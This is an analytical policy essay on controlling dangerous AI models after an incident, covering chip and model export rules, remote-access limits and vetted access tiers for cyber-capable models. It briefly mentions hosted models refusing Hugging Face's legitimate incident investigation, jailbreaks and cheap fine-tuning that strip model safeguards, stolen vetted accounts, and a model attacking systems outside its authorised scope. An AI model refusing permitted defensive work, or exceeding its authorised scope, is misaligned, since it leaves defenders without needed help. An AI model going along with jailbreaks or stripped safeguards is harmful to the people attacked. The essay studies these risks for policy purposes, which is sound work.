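The United States had tried to keep software from crossing borders before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption, which lets only the intended recipient read a message, as a munition. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary by Michael Aaron Cody, recounts how federal investigators pursued Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given it a permanent way into encrypted traffic. By 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules.

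To sell abroad, companies commonly shipped weakened versions with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a group of ordinary workstations to try them all. Foreign buyers who needed something stronger could get it from foreign developers, who worked from the same published mathematics, or copy American programs. Zimmermann's supporters printed his source code as a book, which the rules didn't cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

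The controls mostly affected ordinary users abroad, who accepted whatever came with their browser and had weak protection for years. Anyone with a serious reason to hide something could find the strong version. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened keys and that attackers could force some connections to use them.

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 41 countries, added controls on intrusion software. According to Cody, the vague wording also covered penetration testing, in which companies hire experts to break into their own systems. After security researchers and industry objected, the US Commerce Department withdrew the rule it had proposed to implement the controls. Anyone writing a rule for AI models that are good at hacking faces the same problem, because attackers and defenders use the same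 skill to find flaws.

Cody concludes that controls on an AI model fail as those on encryption did, because a model is a file that someone can send in seconds. Sending Kimi K3 would take more like 19 minutes on a fast line, but the argument applies to any model whose weights are in circulation. It doesn't apply to Fable 5, whose customers never had the file, and the June order did stop everyone from using it. Cody's stronger objection to the order is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available throughout. GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts when AISI tested it.

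The comparison with encryption fails mainly because of hardware. Zimmermann's program ran on a home computer, but running Kimi K3 at a useful speed requires about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory just to hold the weights, or at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A good programmer could also rebuild an encryption program from a published description, whereas rebuilding a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power. And because a model falls behind in months, while a good encryption program can stay secure for decades, a government gains something by keeping the next model from spreading even if it can't recall the last one.

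These differences give a government more ways to restrict access than it had in the 1990s, but running a model with a given level of capability takes less hardware over time. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year.

### Where a control can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage at which people depend on a few companies that a government can regulate. Besides the supply of chips, two plausible chokepoints are the hosting of open-weight models for others and the developer's decision to publish.

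Hosting companies matter because few people can run the largest models themselves. National Law Review reports that Chinese models accounted for roughly 61 per cent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a large service that passes customers' requests to different models. Many people who use a downloadable model evidently never download it. A government could require hosts in its territory to monitor these users and refuse dangerous requests, which would restore most of the powers in the table above over them. A determined attacker could still run the model on rented chips or use a host in another country.

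It is better to regulate the decision to publish, which comes before any copies exist, and China has begun to do so. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes an October draft that would prohibit exports of some AI technologies and require licences for others. Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* lists the thresholds for large models, which include training with $10^{26}$ or more calculations, two trillion or more parameters, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant rankings. Kimi K3 would exceed the parameter threshold. The proposed restrictions would not cover access through websites and apps. The June order did nearly the reverse, restricting hosted access to models whose weights were never going to leave Anthropic. The Chinese approach makes more sense as a precaution, because only publication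 is irreversible.

Chinese developers were already becoming more cautious by November. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of new models before releasing them. The draft may not be the only reason, since Alibaba also has a commercial interest in selling access. Removing an ability should protect better than training a model to refuse, because someone with the weights would have to teach the model the missing skill, which is usually harder than removing a refusal.

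Gomes argues against restricting open weights because people who lose them and get no supervised alternative will turn to informal channels or to providers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight. He cites, among other evidence, a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that people get round bans, but those bans came from employers and the tools were mostly hosted. It doesn't show that restricting weights increases total harm.

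Gomes also points out that hosted models have the same weakness to fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to weaken the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Toh and Jain have a good answer, which is that a provider can detect such an attack and close the account.

There is better evidence that open weights help defenders. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, Hugging Face investigated the attack with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines after hosted models had blocked the work. It could do so because no provider was in a position to refuse, and the same is true for an attacker. Hackers have used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to researchers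 at the security company CrowdStrike, cited by Ding and Anderson.

These arguments are strongest against banning a model after its release. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for banning open-weight models that fail a safety review, but also quotes the usual objection that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. The objection seems right for weights already in circulation, since a ban would have taken away Hugging Face's tool and left the hackers with theirs. The objection is much weaker before release, when a review can still keep the weights from spreading. Just Security calls export controls on open-source models porous and likewise recommends assessing each model's risks and choosing a suitable form of release.

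Gomes' strongest point is about countries that can't train their own models and depend on open weights to avoid relying on foreign providers. But he acknowledges that these countries mostly run smaller versions on ordinary servers because they lack the hardware for larger ones. China's draft thresholds probably wouldn't restrict most of these smaller models. They may not restrict the largest ones either, because the Commerce Ministry has also proposed automatic licences for open-source releases, as the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains.

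## Restricting computing power instead of models

A government that can't recall a published model can still try to limit the hardware that runs it. Kimi K3's weights would fit on a portable drive, but running them at a useful speed takes at least 18 data-centre chips. Restricting compute can therefore affect people who already have the weights, which restricting the model can't do. But it takes effect slowly on anyone who already owns chips, and it affects every model that runs on them.

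### Why chips suit a border

A chip can be in only one place at a time and can't be copied over the internet. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government has few suppliers to watch. Each shipment has a buyer, a quantity and a delivery address that officials can check.

Outsiders can also count chips roughly, but they have no comparable way to count copies of a model. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large data centres to look for foreign sites with links to Chinese customers. About 94 per cent of the capacity it found was at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

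People do smuggle chips, and front companies buy them under false pretences. ChinaTalk reports that US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. But smuggling a thousand chips requires moving more than a hundred heavy servers and finding a building with enough power for them.

Export controls are less effective against chips that have already been exported, because those chips keep working even if the exporter refuses further orders. In guidance dated May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) accepted that bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using chips they already held.

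Renting also makes computing power hard to restrict. A company in Shenzhen can train a model on rented chips in Johor, with only data crossing the border. National Law Review describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of advanced American chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Chinese companies could no longer buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them in these nearby countries.

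### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to deal with this by rationing chips worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted both chips and model weights.

The rule put countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the 18 allies in the top tier, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Buyers in those countries could import as many chips as they liked unless their parent company was based in an arms-embargoed country. China and the other arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier, where BIS would refuse licences by default.

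All other countries were in the middle tier. Each had a default allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of chip power, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 15,832 TPP, so each country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 of them. A government that made satisfactory security commitments to the United States could get up to twice that allowance.

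Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this to Allied rationing in the First World War. The law firm gives India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates as examples of middle-tier countries. Because Poland was in that tier, the rule divided the European Union. A data centre in Berlin faced no cap, while one in Warsaw competed with other Polish buyers for the national allowance. A company could avoid the cap by becoming a validated operator, which involved much stricter compliance checks but gave it access to more than six times its country's allowance.

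The control on weights applied to closed models trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS would generally approve exports of these weights to the 18 allies and refuse them elsewhere. The control could also cover a model that a foreign company had trained abroad, if the company had used advanced chips subject to American export rules.

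BIS announced in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to a new administration and to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The allies' complaint is understandable, because the caps restricted their hospitals and universities along with any smugglers, and no incident in those countries had prompted the caps.

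For the next eighteen months the rule was neither repealed nor enforced, and companies could not be sure which of the older restrictions it had restated still applied. The November 2026 rule removed the country tiers and the control on weights.

### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mostly restricts who may use chips, wherever the chips are. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI throughout, following an executive order, though its requirements are more ordinary than the term suggests.

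A new section of the export regulations, 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, Russia or Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese, as it does under Anthropic's ownership rule.

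The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres are linked if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a single system, even if the only connection is digital. So an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work between linked data centres.

The rule also applies to some chips already abroad. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for Thai banks and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, whoever makes the change needs a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the requirement covers using the chips to train or supply models for the restricted companies. Hosting a model for a large Chinese customer from a foreign data centre might therefore require a licence, although the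 rule no longer controls the model's weights.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule's penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions". BIS can't easily confiscate chips in Malaysia, but it can threaten to restrict the supply of new ones, which an operator needs if it wants to expand.

The rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. ChinaTalk points out that DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If BIS interprets the exemption broadly, it could cover a large share of the computing power the rule was meant to restrict. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, and an inspector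 can't tell which by looking at the building.

Section 744.24 doesn't cover data centres in the United States because, as National Law Review explains, chips installed there have never been exported. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Johor might therefore be able to rent the same kind in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the risk of diversion is high. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. A supplier therefore needs a licence to send the chips to a Malaysian university but not to an American cloud company in Malaysia. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, probably because the rule restores older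 requirements for several groups of countries.

### What the limit allows

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives $989.5\times16=15{,}832$. It takes 758 H100s to exceed 12,000,000 TPP. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also be enough, as would five racks of 72.

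The limit allows 750,000 trillion, or $7.5\times10^{17}$, operations a second at 16 bits. Real training runs keep chips waiting for data much of the time, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of this. A run of $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in the old control on weights, would take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4\times7.5\times10^{17}}\approx3.3\times10^8\ \text{seconds},$$

or about ten and a half years. Using 8-bit numbers could halve that, but five years is still far too long to train a model that will be out of date within months. To finish in 90 days at 16 bits, a company would need about 32,500 H100s, which is 43 times the limit.

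A smaller run of $10^{24}$ operations would fit easily, taking about 39 days, and fine-tuning a downloaded model to remove its refusals usually takes far less computing.

Running a finished model is easier still. At 18 chips per copy, 757 H100s could hold up to 42 copies of Kimi K3, though somewhat fewer in practice because each copy also needs memory for its conversations. That would be plenty for a group of hackers, so the limit hardly affects small-scale misuse. But it would be too few for a company selling a chatbot to tens of millions of users across a country, which is why ChinaTalk says the limit also restricts large deployments.

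Splitting the work among operators widens the difference between running models and training them. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators without exceeding the limit at any of them. It could run separate copies of a model at all ten, because the copies don't need to communicate. A single large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly, and connecting the ten sites to do that would probably make them linked data centres.

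In addition to the 12,000,000 limit, BIS now reads a 2023 control as requiring a licence when a restricted company is a data centre's main user, based on a 50 per cent test. A small data centre that mostly serves one Chinese company could need a licence even if it has only a few hundred chips.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's computing power, and about a third of what Chinese laboratories could use to train the most advanced models. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of this rented capacity that the rule stops would put China's frontier computing power a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028.

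ChinaTalk acknowledges that these estimates are rough. They depend heavily on how many licences BIS approves and how much capacity leaks through intermediaries. They also measure computing power rather than model capabilities, and the gap in capabilities is probably narrower because Chinese developers can learn from American ones. Even so, a delay of months could be worthwhile, since open-weight models take roughly that long to catch up with closed ones, but it wouldn't help anyone respond to a jailbreak on the day it was discovered.

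### Checking who rents the chips

The rule depends on data centres knowing their customers. Banks call such checks "know your customer", and the November rule extends them to the customer's customer. A company that sells chips to a foreign data centre must find out how the data centre screens the customers who rent those chips, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers.

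Without such a duty, sellers would have a good reason not to ask, because the licence requirement applies only if they have "knowledge" of the restricted use. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly likely. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS therefore presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

The checks are most likely to work on large, established tenants. A company that rents 30,000 chips for three months signs a contract, pays a large bill and probably negotiates in person, so the operator has many chances to identify it. A shell company that rents 500 chips for a week is much harder to identify, and the operator may have little reason to try.

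BIS has used the same kind of check for sales to China. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets conditions for licences to export certain advanced chips there. The buyer must screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The exporter also can't send China more than half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers. BIS is relying on buyers in China to enforce American restrictions on their own customers, which seems unreliable unless someone outside the company can inspect its records.

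### Checking where a chip is

Paperwork can also be wrong about where a chip ended up. One way to check is to time the chip's reply to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows that this particular chip answered, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

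Light covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. If the reply comes back in 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is no more than

$$\frac{300{,}000\ \text{km/s}\times0.010\ \text{s}}{2}=1{,}500\ \text{km}$$

from the server. Signals in fibre-optic cables travel at about two thirds of that speed, and the chip needs time to produce its signature, so the true distance is usually much shorter.

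Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data centre in Johor and puts its server in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A 10-millisecond reply rules out Shenzhen but not most of the rest of Malaysia, though servers in several cities could narrow the area.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can't appear closer than it is. Slow replies are harder to interpret, because a 30-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from a chip in Johor on a congested network. An inspector would need to repeat the test and might still have to visit. The check also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device that stays in Johor.

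Location checks also need preparation. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export. The November 2026 rule relies on customer records and reports instead. That fits the problem it addresses, because a location check wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting chips in Johor if the chips were where the exporter said they were.

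### What could work on the day of an incident

The usefulness of restricting compute depends on who has the model. In June, Anthropic's customers used Fable 5 through chips that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so taking chips away from foreign customers would have achieved nothing. Restricting compute makes more sense if someone has stolen a model's weights or a developer has published weights that turn out to be dangerous.

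A cloud provider can close a suspicious customer's account and stop the customer's programs within minutes, without a new rule or the customer's cooperation. A ban on chip shipments can also start quickly, but it only affects chips that haven't arrived.

Suppose a company in an excluded country owns 10,000 chips, rents 10,000 more from a foreign cloud provider, and receives 500 new ones a month. A shipment ban that lasted eighteen days, as the June restriction did, would withhold about 300 chips, or 1.5 per cent of what the company already uses. If the cloud provider cut it off, the company would lose half its computing power that day. It would still have far more than the 18 chips needed to run a copy of Kimi K3, so neither measure would stop it from using a stolen model of that size.

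A ban may not stop chips already in transit. WilmerHale notes that under the November rule, shipments in transit on the publication date may proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days. An eighteen-day ban with the same clause might end before some of those shipments arrived.

| Measure | How soon it can start | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider closes an account | Minutes or hours | The customer's own chips and other providers |
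| BIS letter requiring a licence | The same day, if the recipient obeys | Anyone who doesn't receive a letter |
| Shipment ban | Days, with possible exceptions for goods in transit | Chips already installed |
| A new rule like the one of November 2026 | Months, plus 90 days for existing services | Small rentals and, for now, rentals in the United States |

A letter from BIS could oblige a cloud provider to restrict access to computing power, which would otherwise be the provider's choice. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the agency can use such letters to require a licence for chips that it considers too likely to serve a restricted data-centre use. If the operator is abroad, though, the letter's effect depends entirely on the threat of penalties or of losing future chips.

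The rule also lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Secretary could use this to impose a regional restriction quickly after an incident, but it would mainly affect new shipments, including those to people in the country who weren't involved.

Providers sometimes act before a legal order. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent for five years, but dropped the deal in early November after American officials objected. If those were H100s, the lease would have been more than 130 times the limit in the rule that followed. It is unclear how many of the chips Tencent was already using, so the case doesn't show how quickly a provider could shut down a tenant of that size. It does suggest that officials can persuade a provider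 to refuse a very large customer without publishing their evidence, much as they apparently persuaded OpenAI to limit a release in June.

A cutoff is also easier to reverse than a shipment ban. If the suspicion is wrong, the provider can reopen the account, and a customer that saved its work may lose only a few days. A buyer that misses a delivery of chips may have to wait months for the next one. But a provider usually can't tell a stolen model from an ordinary one without examining the customer's files, and changing a few weights would defeat a simple comparison with the original. The provider would probably have to cut off the whole customer, including any hospital or research group that rents computing power through the same account.

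## Access for vetted users instead of regions

A provider that blocks a whole country or a whole cloud customer also cuts off many people who had nothing to do with the incident. It can instead limit the dangerous functions to users it has reason to trust, by sorting users into access tiers that each get a different degree of access. A user's tier depends on who they are, what they need the model for, and which safeguards they accept, such as monitoring, but in principle not on their country.

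Access to models can be tiered by country, like access to chips under the American rule of January 2025, or by capability. Under tiering by capability, everyone can use the model, but classifiers block its most dangerous functions, as with Fable 5. Developers usually limit capabilities for the public and vet people who need those limits removed.

| | By country | By capability | By trust |
|---|---|---|---|
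| What access depends on | Location, nationality or ownership | What the user asks for | The user's identity, work and security |
| Hospital security team in an excluded country | Loses the model | Keeps the model without its hacking functions | Can apply for the hacking functions |
| Criminal in a permitted country | Keeps everything | Keeps the model without its hacking functions | Has to get past a reviewer |
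| Usual way round it | A VPN or false papers | A jailbreak | A false application or a stolen account |

### From Project Glasswing to open applications

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations it had chosen, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June, based in over 15 countries. The company looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

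In the same post, Anthropic predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need such tools. Two hundred members is a tenth of one per cent of even 200,000, so invitations were never going to be enough. In October the company merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target wait |
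|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins and writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals must pass an identity check, while organisations provide their registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a company's own testers also need evidence such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government review each application for Specialized Access together. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), existing Glasswing members move into that top tier and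 need no new approval for the models they already use.

Anthropic tested how much each access tier unlocks by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations, five times each. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68 per cent. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives nearly the same rate, 67.6 per cent, for the model with no safeguards.

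For attacks like these, the classifiers provide most of the protection in the lowest tier and almost none in the middle one. Once a red team is approved, safety depends mainly on whether Anthropic chose the right people and notices misuse afterwards, although some real-time blocks remain, for example on deploying ransomware. The test did not measure how often Defense Access blocks the defensive work it is supposed to allow.

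The split between Fable and Mythos remains in place after the June order. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the late-2026 versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are again the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable to the public and Mythos to cyber defenders and life scientists who pass verification. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent, which suggests that the safeguards barely reduce performance outside the areas they are meant to restrict.

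Anthropic also helps defenders without giving them direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to use its Claude Security product to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes but can't prompt Mythos themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because a malicious user needs direct access to steer the model towards an attack. A list of flaws could still help someone who had stolen another company's code, but that person couldn't have Mythos write the exploit.

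### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI used a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The company believed Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning the model could find unknown flaws and build attacks on them without human help. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails*, Astra went first to businesses in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for approved security users, and OpenAI planned a more heavily guarded version for paying ChatGPT customers. Vetted businesses therefore got the model earlier and with fewer guardrails, but at that stage both versions withheld the most advanced cyber functions.

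Daybreak already had two levels. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* calls them Blue and Red, after the security industry's terms for defenders and simulated attackers. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reported that the higher level included a more advanced model. In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for people who look for exploitable flaws. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training addresses a risk that vetting can't, because a model may attack the wrong system even when the tester is honest.

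### How foreign users fare

Foreign organisations can get vetted access, but theirs is less certain than that of American organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, received access in June. The export order cut off every member ten days later, and American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5.

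By autumn, ordinary foreign companies could join the lowest tier. Interact Software's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) announced that the firm, which makes internal websites for companies and has a base in Manchester, had received Defense Access. Foreign companies' access to the top tier is harder to judge, because a British company that tests power grids has to go through a review that involves the US government, and Anthropic's rules don't specify how much weight the government's view carries.

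Vetting also hasn't replaced Anthropic's regional rules. An applicant needs a paid account, which a hospital's security team in Ukrainian-held Kherson presumably couldn't get, so its application would fail before anyone reviewed its work.

India's national cyber emergency team, CERT-In, was using Mythos by November. According to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*, a senior official said the agency was running only small experiments because it didn't want to put sensitive government data on servers it doesn't control. The worry is reasonable, because a thorough scan would leave a record of India's weak points with an American company, and the Financial Times had reported in June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. By contrast, American agencies' approved security teams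 can use Mythos 5.2 in Amazon's cloud region for US government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

### The three-tier proposal

Anthropic and OpenAI define their own access tiers and decide who belongs in them. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to do this instead, with an international standards body publishing common criteria. Their Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model sorts AI systems into tiers by risk, and a system's tier determines how much vetting its users need.

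Tier 1, for learning, contains deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, contains stronger models whose users may have to register and prove their identity. Tier 3 contains frontier models, which only vetted organisations may use. Full records are kept, and the weights are not public.

An institute would score a system from 1 to 3 on four criteria:

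- **Capability**, judged mainly by tests of dangerous abilities. Training compute and ordinary benchmarks are rougher guides.
- **Autonomy**, on a scale from answering single prompts to acquiring resources or starting other agents without help.
- **Consequences in its field**, so that a model for controlling power stations ranks above an equally capable general one.
- **Usage and safety**, meaning what the developer offers the system for and how well its safeguards have held up.

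The highest score decides the tier:

$$T=\max\{T_C,\,T_A,\,T_D,\,T_S\}.$$

A developer therefore can't get a dangerous model into Tier 1 by calling it a study aid. If someone shows that a model's safeguards can be removed, the institute restricts access to it as tightly as its tier allows, or moves it up a tier until the developer supplies evidence that it is safe.

Heron, the hypothetical model introduced at the start, shows how this could work after an incident. Suppose that before release an institute scores it 2 for capability, 2 for autonomy because it carries out plans with human checkpoints, 1 for its field, and 2 for usage and safety. Its tier is the highest of these scores, $\max\{2,2,1,2\}=2$, so anyone who registers and proves their identity can use it.

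Then the university team finds the prompt that produces attack code for water pumps. The institute raises the safety score to 3, which makes the tier $\max\{2,2,1,3\}=3$. Northgate has to close Heron to ordinary registered users and can keep serving only vetted organisations. A water company in one of the fifty-four countries outside the original boundary can keep using Heron if it passes the vetting, while a hobbyist in country A loses access.

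The institute now has to retest Heron, because the prompt may have revealed an ability that the first tests missed. If the attack code turns out to be crude, Northgate can train a better classifier to return the safety score and the tier to 2, and the restriction could last only a few weeks. But if Heron gives attackers serious help, its capability score rises to 3. The tier is then $\max\{3,2,1,2\}=3$ even with a working classifier, and the restriction could be permanent.

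Taking the highest score makes it hard to miss a dangerous model, but a single score that is too high can restrict a harmless one. If each of the four scores had an independent 5 per cent chance of being too high, and any such error moved the model up a tier, the model would end up in too high a tier about 19 per cent of the time ($1-0.95^4\approx0.19$).

The lack of a tier above 3 is a bigger problem, because the most worrying incidents are likely to involve models already in Tier 3. On a strict reading, Fable 5 would have been in Tier 3 from its release, because its underlying model is Mythos 5. The public couldn't have had access to it, however good its classifiers were. After Amazon's finding, the institute could only have narrowed access among vetted organisations. An institute could avoid this by scoring the model and its safeguards together, but then a single jailbreak might change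 the capability score as well as the safety score. Toh and Jain don't settle which reading is right. They also set no deadline for the institute to examine new evidence, so a provisional move could last indefinitely.

### Why vetting fits the risk better

A person's country is weak evidence of whether they will misuse a model. Their employer, past work and reason for requesting access are better evidence, although none of these is proof. Vetting also lets the provider restore access for defenders without restoring it for everyone, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in late June.

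In the earlier invented example, which had 400 malicious users worldwide, a regional block cut off about 500,000 harmless people for each malicious user it stopped. Vetting could cut off far fewer. Suppose the provider withholds only the hacking functions, and 100,000 security workers need them. Its reviewers wrongly refuse 10,000 of these workers and wrongly approve four malicious users. If the classifiers block the other 396, about 25 security workers lose access to these functions for each malicious user stopped. If half of the 396 get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, the figure is about 50.

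Those 10,000 workers would still have the ordinary model. The comparison leaves out programmers whose harmless requests the classifiers block by mistake, and there could be many of them. It would also look much worse if reviewers couldn't tell attackers from defenders. Anthropic hasn't published an error rate for its reviews, so the real ratio is unknown.

There is some evidence that selected defenders make good use of access. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July. ETV Bharat notes that the count comes from 33 reports covering only some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. Unwire.hk relays a claim by Booz Allen, an American contractor, that one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in twelve days, work that used to take a larger team months.

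Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, though. In October Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". If checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them, admitting more organisations will help less than one would expect from the number of flaws found.

### Waiting lists and kingmakers

Anthropic says high demand has made Red Team reviews take more than two weeks, which is too long for an organisation under attack. Customers who reach Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. Even a two-day wait would have been too long for Hugging Face after the July break-in, when hosted models refused to help it investigate.

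Applying before an attack is the best option. Anthropic also gives Red Team applicants Defense Access during the review if they qualify, which covers most of what a victim needs in the first days after an attack. That doesn't help a small organisation that had never heard of the programme until someone attacked it.

Small firms find it harder to qualify. A testing company without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices, and independent researchers can't apply for it, however skilled they are. These requirements have a sensible purpose, since anyone can register a company and call it a security firm, but they favour organisations that already have a compliance department. OpenAI's subsidised Daybreak places for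 utilities and local governments address only the price.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) makes a broader objection, that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it sells Claude Security, while other security companies need its approval for each product they want to build on the program's models. A refusal might reflect a real risk or protect Anthropic's sales, and the rejected company would struggle to tell which. The company can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

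### Stolen accounts and government lists

Vetting also creates accounts that are worth stealing. In Anthropic's test, an ordinary account completed none of the 50 attacks and a Red Team account completed 34. A thief who takes over a Red Team account can use nearly all of the model's capabilities under a respectable firm's name.

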